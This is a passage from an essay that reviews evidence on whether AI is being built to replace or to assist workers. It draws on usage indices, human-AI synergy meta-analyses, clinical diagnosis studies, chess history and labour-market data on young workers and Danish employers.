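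Li and colleagues built JobBench as an alternative, with 130 tasks in 35 occupations based on duties that workers would like to hand over. Reporters, for instance, want help checking facts, so one task has the agent compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance. The best of 36 combinations of model and software scored 45.9% in May 2026. But the agents still work for up to an hour with nobody to consult, and JobBench does more to change which tasks developers try to automate than to discourage automation. A newspaper could use a high-scoring agent to replace its fact-checkers, even if its reporters welcomed the help.

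A wish to replace workers also seems unlikely to determine what researchers test. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 sets of tests for AI agents with the US labour market. The tests focus overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Other fields where most work is done on computers get very little attention.

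| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Developers have neglected managers' work, which they would be unlikely to do if they chose their targets by how much they could save on wages. Wang and colleagues think convenience matters more, because it is easy to tell an agent what a program should do and to check automatically whether the program works. But tasks that software can check without a person, such as programming, are also easier to automate completely, whatever the researchers intended.

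*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises the field for measuring AI mainly against human performance, in tests ranging from language to the video game StarCraft, but credits this practice with rapid progress. A model that improves on such a test may also become a better assistant, so the tests are only weak evidence of how developers expect customers to use the model.

### How people use Claude

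Anthropic's Economic Index publishes figures on how people use Claude models. It sorts conversations into five patterns and groups those patterns into two categories.

| Pattern | What the user does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task with Claude | Augmentation |
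| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |

Businesses use Claude in a more automated way than individuals do. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses followed automation patterns, compared with about half of chat conversations. Most business use comes through the API, which lets a company's software send requests to the model without anyone typing them. Anthropic (2026) treats conversations on its chat website as consumer use.

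The share of chat conversations classified as augmentation barely changed between November 2025 and February 2026, rising from 52% to 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Automation fell sharply in the API data over the same period, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. Even after that fall, Anthropic (2026) described API workflows as far more likely to be directive.

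The 53% is not a measure of jobs, because less than half of chat conversations in February were for work (42% were personal and 12% were coursework). There is also no obvious way to combine chat and business use into one number. With the September 2025 figures, automation would be about 64% of all use if the two counted equally, but 74% if businesses accounted for nine-tenths of it. The weights would depend on whether one counted conversations, computing power or revenue. Other companies' customers may also behave differently.

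### Why augmentation in a log may not help workers

The index's categories describe one person's conversation, but a pro-worker technology has to make expertise more valuable, including the expertise of people outside that conversation. If a marketing manager who used to hire a freelance copywriter now drafts advertisements in long conversations with Claude, the index would count this as augmentation because the manager takes part throughout, even though the copywriter has lost a client. If an electrician has Claude fill in a safety form and spends the time she saves on a difficult fault, the index would count that as automation, although she may be doing more valuable work than before.

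The business figures have a similar problem, because the records could look the same whether a model assists workers or replaces them. Schneider Electric's engineers correct the reports that their assistant drafts, but a company supplying the model might see only a program's request for a report and the report sent back.

In the newest edition of its index, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users. Of these, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, and people who used Claude in more automated ways were more likely to say so. This counts against treating automated use as a sign of harm. However, a survey of regular users largely misses people who lost their work to AI and have no further reason to use it at work. Respondents also worried more about others than about themselves. Over a third thought a junior colleague had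 more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

### Why employers buy AI

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to lose work. All the companies were US customers of Anthropic, and the researchers chose them for variety, so the interviews can't show how common each experience is.

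Reduced hiring doesn't show why a company bought AI. Suppose a firm with 100 accountants expects 20% more work next year and would normally hire 20 more people. Instead, it buys a tool that lets each accountant do 20% more and hires nobody. Its managers may have wanted only to grow, its staff may use the tool collaboratively, and it has laid off no one, but it has 20 fewer jobs than it would have had without the tool. The employment figures would be the same if the managers had bought the tool to avoid hiring.

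Anthropic's own workforce is equally hard to interpret. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Programmers were producing more code per person and sales staff were closing more sales, but junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Hiring managers were putting more emphasis on judgement and less on technical expertise, so AI tools may have made some skills more valuable and others less valuable.

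### What workers want automated

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues compared what workers want with what developers offer. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on computers. Workers considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task completely. A panel of 52 AI experts rated how well existing systems could do it.

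For 46.1% of the tasks, workers were positive about automation, giving it an average rating above 3. Their most common reason was that it would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%. One worker there wanted AI to make the work less repetitive but added, "No content creation."

Shao and colleagues also report that "equal partnership" with AI was the most commonly desired arrangement in 47 of the 104 occupations. However, the survey asked workers how much collaboration they would need to complete the task effectively, not what arrangement they would like, and "equal partnership" is the researchers' name for the answer "moderate collaboration needed". For 47.5% of tasks, workers gave a higher level than the experts considered necessary, perhaps because they wanted to stay involved or because they underestimated the technology.

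To see where investment goes, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks. They found that 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate. But the average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between tasks workers wanted automated and tasks they didn't, which suggests that investors pay little attention to workers' wishes rather than targeting work people want to keep. The method counts companies instead of dollars, and a match doesn't show whether a start-up's product assists people or replaces them.

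A more basic limitation for judging pro-worker AI is that the audit covers only existing tasks, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't detect a tool that would create new ones. Workers who want to hand over a task to free up time are also assuming that their employer will still want the rest of their time.

### Companies that sell collaboration

The market does produce tools for people who keep their jobs, such as Schneider's assistant and the patent office's search tool. Some start-ups have made collaboration between people and AI their purpose. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, said at launch that it would build systems that work with people instead of focusing only on fully autonomous ones. It raised about $2 billion that year. Humans&, whose founders include former employees of Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million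 in early 2026 on a similar promise.

These companies show that investors will fund the idea of collaboration, which counts against the claim that the industry has only one vision. But their launch statements are no better evidence of what they will eventually sell than OpenAI's charter is of what OpenAI will sell.

Most of the money in AI goes into general models, which are hard to classify as aimed at either replacing workers or helping them. Anthropic's June data show that how people use a model depends heavily on the product built around it. A typical article took 13 rounds of conversation to write in Claude's chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic also rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap came from people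 delegating more when doing the same tasks. When both products ran on the same model, Sonnet, the gap was 0.26 points.

Spending money on training a better model does not by itself favour replacing people. Developers can still train a model in ways that do, for example by training it to finish long tasks without asking anyone. The critics' case would be stronger if it focused on that kind of training and on product design, where the choice between assisting and replacing people is easier to see.

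### What would settle the question

Companies usually estimate the benefits of a large software purchase before making it. Researchers could collect a random sample of these estimates and check how much of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people and how much from new or better services. This would show motives that employment figures don't. AI developers could also report how much staff time and computing power they spend on making models work unattended, and how much on making them useful to people who stay involved in the work.

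To learn who gains, researchers would need to link usage records to payrolls. They would need to track both the people who use AI and the people who previously did the work, including freelancers and contractors, because the copywriter in the earlier example does not appear in any log. They would also need to record tasks that did not exist before the tool arrived.

Even a complete count would show only how much development aims at replacement, not whether that is too much, as the critics claim. Testing their claim requires comparing returns. A government or foundation could fund a random selection of promising pro-worker tools that companies had turned down, then measure what they added to output and pay. The critics would be right if these tools created more value per dollar than the automation products companies chose instead, even if automation received only a third of the money. If the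 tools created less, even a 90% share for automation would not show that companies had chosen badly.

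## Whether people working with AI outperform AI alone

A tool that keeps people involved is worth more than one that replaces them only if the people add more to the result than they cost. Most experiments don't test this, because they compare people who have an AI with people who don't, not with the AI alone. An AI can look very useful in that comparison even when the person using it makes its answers worse.

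Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, treat these as separate questions. "Human augmentation" means that people do better with the AI than without it. Human-AI synergy is harder to achieve, because the person and the AI together have to beat whichever of them is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction before giving their own answer:

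| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Change from person alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people at both tasks. But the AI alone was better at detecting fake reviews than people working with it, while people and the AI together were better at identifying birds than either was alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one would therefore have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

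### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, which puts accuracy, speed and quality on a common scale. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The size of the gain or loss depended on the task and on whether people or AI performed better alone.

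| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. A plausible reason for the difference is that writing a document involves a lot of routine text, which the AI can produce while the person supplies the ideas.

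Whether the person or the AI is better at the task matters more for the future of work. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and if this pattern holds, adding a person will lower quality more often. But the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and it partly reflects how researchers designed them. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, which can easily lower accuracy when the person is worse at the task. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their small average gain could be due to chance.

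Most of those experiments used older AI that classifies images or predicts outcomes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had covered 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. People with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. This loss is larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't evidence that teams have got worse.

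The new estimate of synergy relies on just 54 experiments, because only about one in eight measured how the AI did alone. Leaving out the outliers reduces the loss to 0.20. The researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain. They included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested are well behind the best available in late 2026.

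Two features of the method make teams look slightly worse than they are. When a person and an AI are about equally good, choosing the higher of their two scores after the experiment makes the baseline slightly too high, because luck partly determines which score is higher. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, because there would be no solo score for comparison. Some of the new tasks that Acemoglu and colleagues hope for would be of this kind.

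In the 2026 data, teams came closer to synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most of the experiments had ignored ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with synergy when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. This makes sense, because a convincing explanation is of little use to people who never find out how often the AI's explanations are wrong.

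### Why radiologists did not benefit from a better AI

Radiology is a good place to look for synergy because radiologists know things that the AI does not. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimates of the probability of disease, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers then judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

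The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists towards them but did not improve their accuracy on average. Autor and Manyika describe this result as a decline in accuracy, which overstates it. The estimates improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information to add. By the study's estimate, someone who combined the AI's information and the radiologists' perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the participants.

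The radiologists made two mistakes that together explain the results. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which alone would only have reduced the benefit of using it. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both relied on the same X-ray, and this can make a diagnosis worse. Suppose a radiologist sees a cloudy patch and puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2. The AI then flags pneumonia, which it does six times as often for patients who have it as for patients who don't. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should multiply her odds by six, giving 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI was responding to the same patch, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 60%.

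Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a case should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

| | Correct on the 80 confident cases | Correct on the 20 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Radiologist alone | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| AI takes the 80, radiologist takes the 20 | 76 | 16 | 92 |

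Dividing the cases gives the best result even though the radiologist and the AI work separately. However, the radiologist now reads 20 cases instead of 100. A hospital could achieve synergy this way and still employ far fewer radiologists, unless cheaper readings led doctors to order many more scans.

Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design. It was built to read scans the way a radiologist does, so it could not discuss a disagreement or take the patient's history into account. The radiologist could only accept or reject its estimate. Language models can do both, but doctors have had similar trouble with them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due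 to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used it may have gained so little because they did not trust its answers or did not know how to question it.

Combining people's and models' answers by formula seems to work better. In a 2025 study, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues statistically combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with diagnoses that five language models had made separately. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. This is good evidence that physicians had useful information the models of the time lacked, but it doesn't show that a doctor who reads an AI's answer can combine it effectively with their own knowledge.

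Which workers AI helps most also matters for pay. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested AI advice on treating strokes. With the advice, doctors who were not stroke specialists improved from 60% to 85% of decisions correct, and junior specialists improved from 67% to 83%. The experts' gains were too small to distinguish from chance. This is a large benefit for patients whose hospital has no specialist, but it also erased the junior specialists' lead over non-specialists, and the scarcity of their skill supports their pay.

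### Whether using AI builds or erodes skill

A single session with an AI cannot show how a person's own ability changes over time. This matters for synergy because people who lose their skills, or never acquire them, will have less to add later.

In the best-known experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version, or with only their books and notes. The tutoring version gave hints that teachers had helped to write and avoided giving the answer. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam that followed, when no one could use AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI.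 The tutor's users did about as well as students without AI, so the hints prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice did not lead to more learning.

Adults learning a job skill had a similar problem. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. The half who could use an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. They then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without AI. The AI users who did well on the quiz had typically asked the assistant to explain concepts. They may have been more interested in learning, so their scores do not prove that asking for explanations would help everyone.

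AI can also teach well when it is designed to teach. In a study of 194 Harvard physics students, Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor used at home with a well-regarded form of classroom teaching. Each student tried both, on different topics, and students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The comparison covered only two lessons, so it does not show how long they remembered the material.

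Evidence on experienced professionals is weaker. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The study was not randomized, and the clinics became much busier over the same period, so fatigue or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. A drop of six percentage points is still large enough to worry about, because finding these growths early helps prevent cancer.

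Autor and Manyika think losing a skill is dangerous when a person has to take over from a machine in an emergency. It does little harm if nobody will need the skill again, and few drivers suffer because they never learned to use a clutch. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and a startled crew with little recent practice at flying by hand put a working aircraft into a fatal stall. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in front of the pilot, who keeps flying. Airlines found that pilots using these displays had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres than automatic landing systems did, although the displays automate less.

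Pilots who already know how to fly can keep in practice with simulators, but it is harder to see how people will become experts if AI does the simple work beginners used to learn from. An employer who pays for that training may also lose the trainee to a competitor, so each employer has some reason to leave the training to others. This problem would be temporary if AI soon replaced the experts too, but very harmful if that took another 20 years.

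### The 2026 diagnosis study

Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI was not ready to automate most expert work. Autor and Manyika had made a stronger prediction in August 2025, that full automation would probably remain out of reach for most of the next decade. A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 has made it harder to argue that expert judgement is safe from AI.

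The study used a test built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). Earlier tests usually gave the AI all the facts at once. In this one, the doctor or AI starts with a few sentences, such as that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model reveals each finding only when asked for it. Microsoft's system has one model play five roles, including a challenger who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and a steward who rejects expensive tests that would reveal little.

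EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results:

| | Microsoft's AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The very hard cases exaggerate the gap because the physicians were generalists working alone, who in a hospital would have sent many of these patients to specialists. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the AI still led by 33 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to real patients, who may forget symptoms or describe them badly. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) warns that studies based on written cases do not establish that a system is safe or effective in real care.

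The critics' statement was about automating expert work, and diagnosing a written case is only part of a doctor's job. The statement also fits other evidence from 2026, such as AI agents' low scores on JobBench in May. But diagnosis is one of the hardest parts of medicine and the one that takes longest to learn. If AI diagnoses better than most doctors, the rest of the job may need less expertise, even if a person still has to do it.

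Published comparisons also tend to understate what current AI can do. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reported in May on emergency-room diagnoses by o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024.

The physicians in Microsoft's study worked without AI, so the study does not show whether a doctor could improve on the AI's 83%. A rough calculation suggests that there is little room for improvement. If physicians were as likely to solve the cases the AI gets wrong as any others, they would solve 36% of the remaining 17%, or about six cases in every 100. A doctor who reviewed the AI's answers, corrected those six mistakes and never overruled a correct answer would raise the score to 89%. But if she also overruled one in 14 of the correct answers, she would cancel the gain. She would probably correct fewer than six mistakes, too, because the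 cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for everyone.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The study will use real patients instead of simulated ones, but it will not test doctors working with the AI either. A better design would add two groups of doctors who see the AI's assessment, one from the start and the other only after committing to their own diagnosis.

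### How long people helped computers play chess

Chess shows that people can remain useful for years after a machine overtakes them, but also that their usefulness can end. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov at "advanced chess", a new form of the game in which both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have cancelled out much of his advantage in calculation, as the stroke software did for junior specialists.

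In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines to look deeply into the right positions. At that point a person with a good method could still improve the play of a program that would easily have beaten that person alone.

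This advantage faded as chess programs improved. By the late 2010s, strong players generally thought a person added little or nothing to the best programs. In correspondence chess, where players can use computers and have days to choose a move, almost all top-level games now end in draws. The draws make any human contribution hard to detect, although they may be partly because chess is a draw when both sides play well.

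So the useful partnership lasted ten to twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. A similar period in medicine would be long enough for a hospital that needs four years to recover the cost of an assistant for its nurses, but too short to protect a nurse starting her career. We cannot infer from chess whether other fields will move at the same speed. Computers and players see the same board and the rules never change, so chess is a reasonable guide to tasks that consist only of judgement. It is a poor guide to jobs in which people contribute something else, such as physically examining a patient.

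### Which human contributions might last

A person may have information the AI lacks, as the radiologists did when they saw the clinical history. This advantage often depends more on access to data than on ability. Agarwal and colleagues say that logistics and privacy rules made clinical histories hard to use for training, but Microsoft designed its system to request the history. As hospitals connect AI to their records, much of this advantage will probably disappear. Knowledge that nobody writes down may remain an advantage the longest, such as a nurse's knowledge that a certain patient never complains unless something is badly wrong.

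Better language models affect physical work less. In Microsoft's test, software supplied the results of physical examinations, but in a clinic someone has to feel the patient's abdomen. People will have to do this until robots can do it safely and cheaply, but those people may not need to be doctors, because a medical technician could follow an AI's instructions on where to press and what to report.

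Clients have mixed preferences between humans and AI. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of studies published between 2020 and 2025, found that evaluators frequently rated written replies from AI as more empathetic than those from physicians. The studies covered short written exchanges and had no data on long-term trust, so they are little help in deciding who should sit with a dying patient. Some people will want a human even if the AI is better at everything that can be measured, just as people still pay to watch chess grandmasters whom a phone could beat. This preference need not weaken as AI improves, but the chess audience supports only a small number of players, and patients may change their minds if seeing a human doctor costs ten times as much.

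A person may also be needed to take responsibility, however accurate the AI is. The law may require a licensed doctor to approve a diagnosis, and a patient harmed by a mistake will want someone to answer for it. But legislators could remove the requirement, or a hospital could accept liability for its software as it does for its other equipment. Responsibility is also a weak basis for employment. If the doctor's only role is to sign, one doctor can sign for hundreds of cases a day, and she would take the blame for decisions she had no time to check.

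Oversight is the hardest of these to judge, because experiments that measure average accuracy can miss its main benefit, which is preventing rare disasters. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 10,000 prescriptions written by an AI. She wrongly delays 20 of them, at a cost of $100 each, and stops one fatal overdose. She has made the system less accurate overall, but she is still well worth employing. This benefit grows as AI systems take on more important decisions.

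However, the overseer may become less able to prevent a mistake over the same period. The remaining mistakes are harder to recognise, and her attention and skills may fade, as some users of AI agents found. An employer could slow this decline by having her handle some cases without AI and by adding known errors to her queue to see whether she catches them. Both measures cost money and slow her work, so an employer who sees only average accuracy will be tempted to skip them.

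## What AI has done so far to jobs, pay and expertise

Economists have followed workers in real companies to study how many people employers keep and what they pay them, which tests of AI's accuracy can't show. The results differ between people who already have a job and people who are looking for one.

### Who gained in a call centre

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average.

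The least experienced and least skilled agents became faster and better at the job. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. In a 2023 version of the study, the gain was 34% for novices and low-skilled agents and close to zero for the best ones. The researchers think the assistant passes on the best agents' methods, although they call their evidence suggestive.

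This helps novices but may make experience less valuable. Suppose a novice solves two problems an hour and an experienced agent solves three, so the company can afford to pay the experienced agent 50% more. If the assistant makes the novice 34% faster and doesn't help the experienced agent, the experienced agent's lead shrinks to 12%. The novice is now worth more to the company but can expect a much smaller raise for becoming experienced.

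The study measured output rather than pay, so the smaller raise is a prediction. It also doesn't show how many agents the company will need. If each agent solves 15% more problems and customers don't bring more of them, 87 agents can do the work of 100. Because some agents leave every year, the company could get down to 87 by hiring fewer replacements. The 2023 version also found that agents with the assistant were less likely to quit, which would leave even fewer openings. The tool could therefore make it harder for applicants to get hired, even if it helps novices who already have the job.

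### The 19% gap for young workers

US payroll records show a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. In an August 2026 revision, with data up to June, they found no widespread job losses from AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations.

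An occupation is "exposed" if a language model could speed up many of its tasks. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, reports that young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. For every 100 jobs young workers held at the start, they now hold 89 in the exposed occupations, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they hold in the others.

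The 19% is therefore not the share of young people who have lost work to AI. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer still has a job, but her choice widens the gap by making the exposed group smaller and the other group larger. If the exposed occupations accounted for 40% of young workers' jobs at the start, total employment in this age group would have risen by 1.6%.

The gap has grown from 15% in July 2025, and experienced workers have no comparable gap. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay has changed little, although the data don't include bonuses or company shares.

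The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This is what Acemoglu and colleagues would expect, and it is some of the best evidence that the difference between the two uses matters for jobs. But the occupations also differ in other ways that might explain the pattern. For example, a task that someone can hand to an AI with one written request may also be easy to send to a contractor abroad.

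The type of knowledge an occupation needs also seems to matter. Employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely more on knowledge from practice. New graduates mostly offer employers the first kind, and language models have learned from many of the same texts. Experience may not protect people for long, though, if companies record how their best staff work. The call-centre assistant seems to have passed on some of that practical knowledge.

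### Interest rates, overhiring and education

When the gap opened, young workers in exposed jobs might have struggled anyway. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic started cutting back.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have good answers to both of these explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for exposure to interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, exposed young workers' position relative to their peers had already returned to about its pre-pandemic level, so the later fall was not just a correction for overhiring.

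Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many exposed jobs require a degree, and the gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for education, so part of it may come from weaker demand for graduates in general. But if AI contributed to that weaker demand, adjusting for education would also hide some of AI's effect.

Some of the divergence also began before many people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13% relative decline for the most exposed young workers, a different measure from the 19%, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze. Estimates of this type from the revised data still show a decline, but they depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation. The researchers describe the results as early indicators and say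 they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

Studies of unemployment have found much smaller effects. Noahpinion, in *AI and jobs, again*, describes an earlier comparison by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. It found no detectable difference in unemployment between workers more and less exposed to AI on three of five measures of exposure, and a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points on the other two. These findings and the larger effects found elsewhere could both be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café instead is not counted as unemployed.

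### What Danish employers did

Measures of exposure show where AI could be useful, but not which employers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected data on actual use by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared changes in pay and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and those who hadn't.

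Two years after ChatGPT's release, researchers found no average effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and their estimates ruled out an effect larger than 2%, even among people who used chatbots every day.

But chatbots had changed how people worked. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried them for work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with chatbot initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% where the employer had done nothing. Pro-worker AI is supposed to create this kind of new work, but it had not raised pay, possibly because checking a chatbot's draft doesn't yet require scarce expertise.

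Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work that doesn't require formal credentials. Those who moved had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average. Chatbots may have given them access to expertise they lacked, but people who try a new tool early may also be more likely to look for a better job.

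The Danish data are also the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline in jobs for young people. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Danish occupations exposed to AI, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If employers were replacing beginners with chatbots, we would expect a larger decline at the workplaces that encouraged their use.

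However, this comparison cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups. An advertising agency that bans chatbots might still hire fewer juniors because its clients now write their own advertisements with AI. The two groups are also harder to tell apart because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to promote them.

The records also end in December 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then, particularly at working without supervision. If the Danish findings also hold for the United States, AI probably explains little of the gap that had opened by then. It could explain more of the later widening, but testing this would require a similar study with records from 2025 and 2026.

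### Automating the easy or the hard part of a job

When a machine takes over part of a job, the effect on pay depends on which part it takes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two US occupations that lost a lot of routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018.

| | Change in real hourly pay | Change in number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

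Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which were the easy parts of an accounting clerk's job. The clerks who remained spent more time finding and solving problems in the accounts. Fewer people could do this, so the occupation shrank and its pay rose. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the hard parts, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. The remaining work was mostly counting items and stocking shelves, which many more people could do, so the occupation grew and its pay fell.

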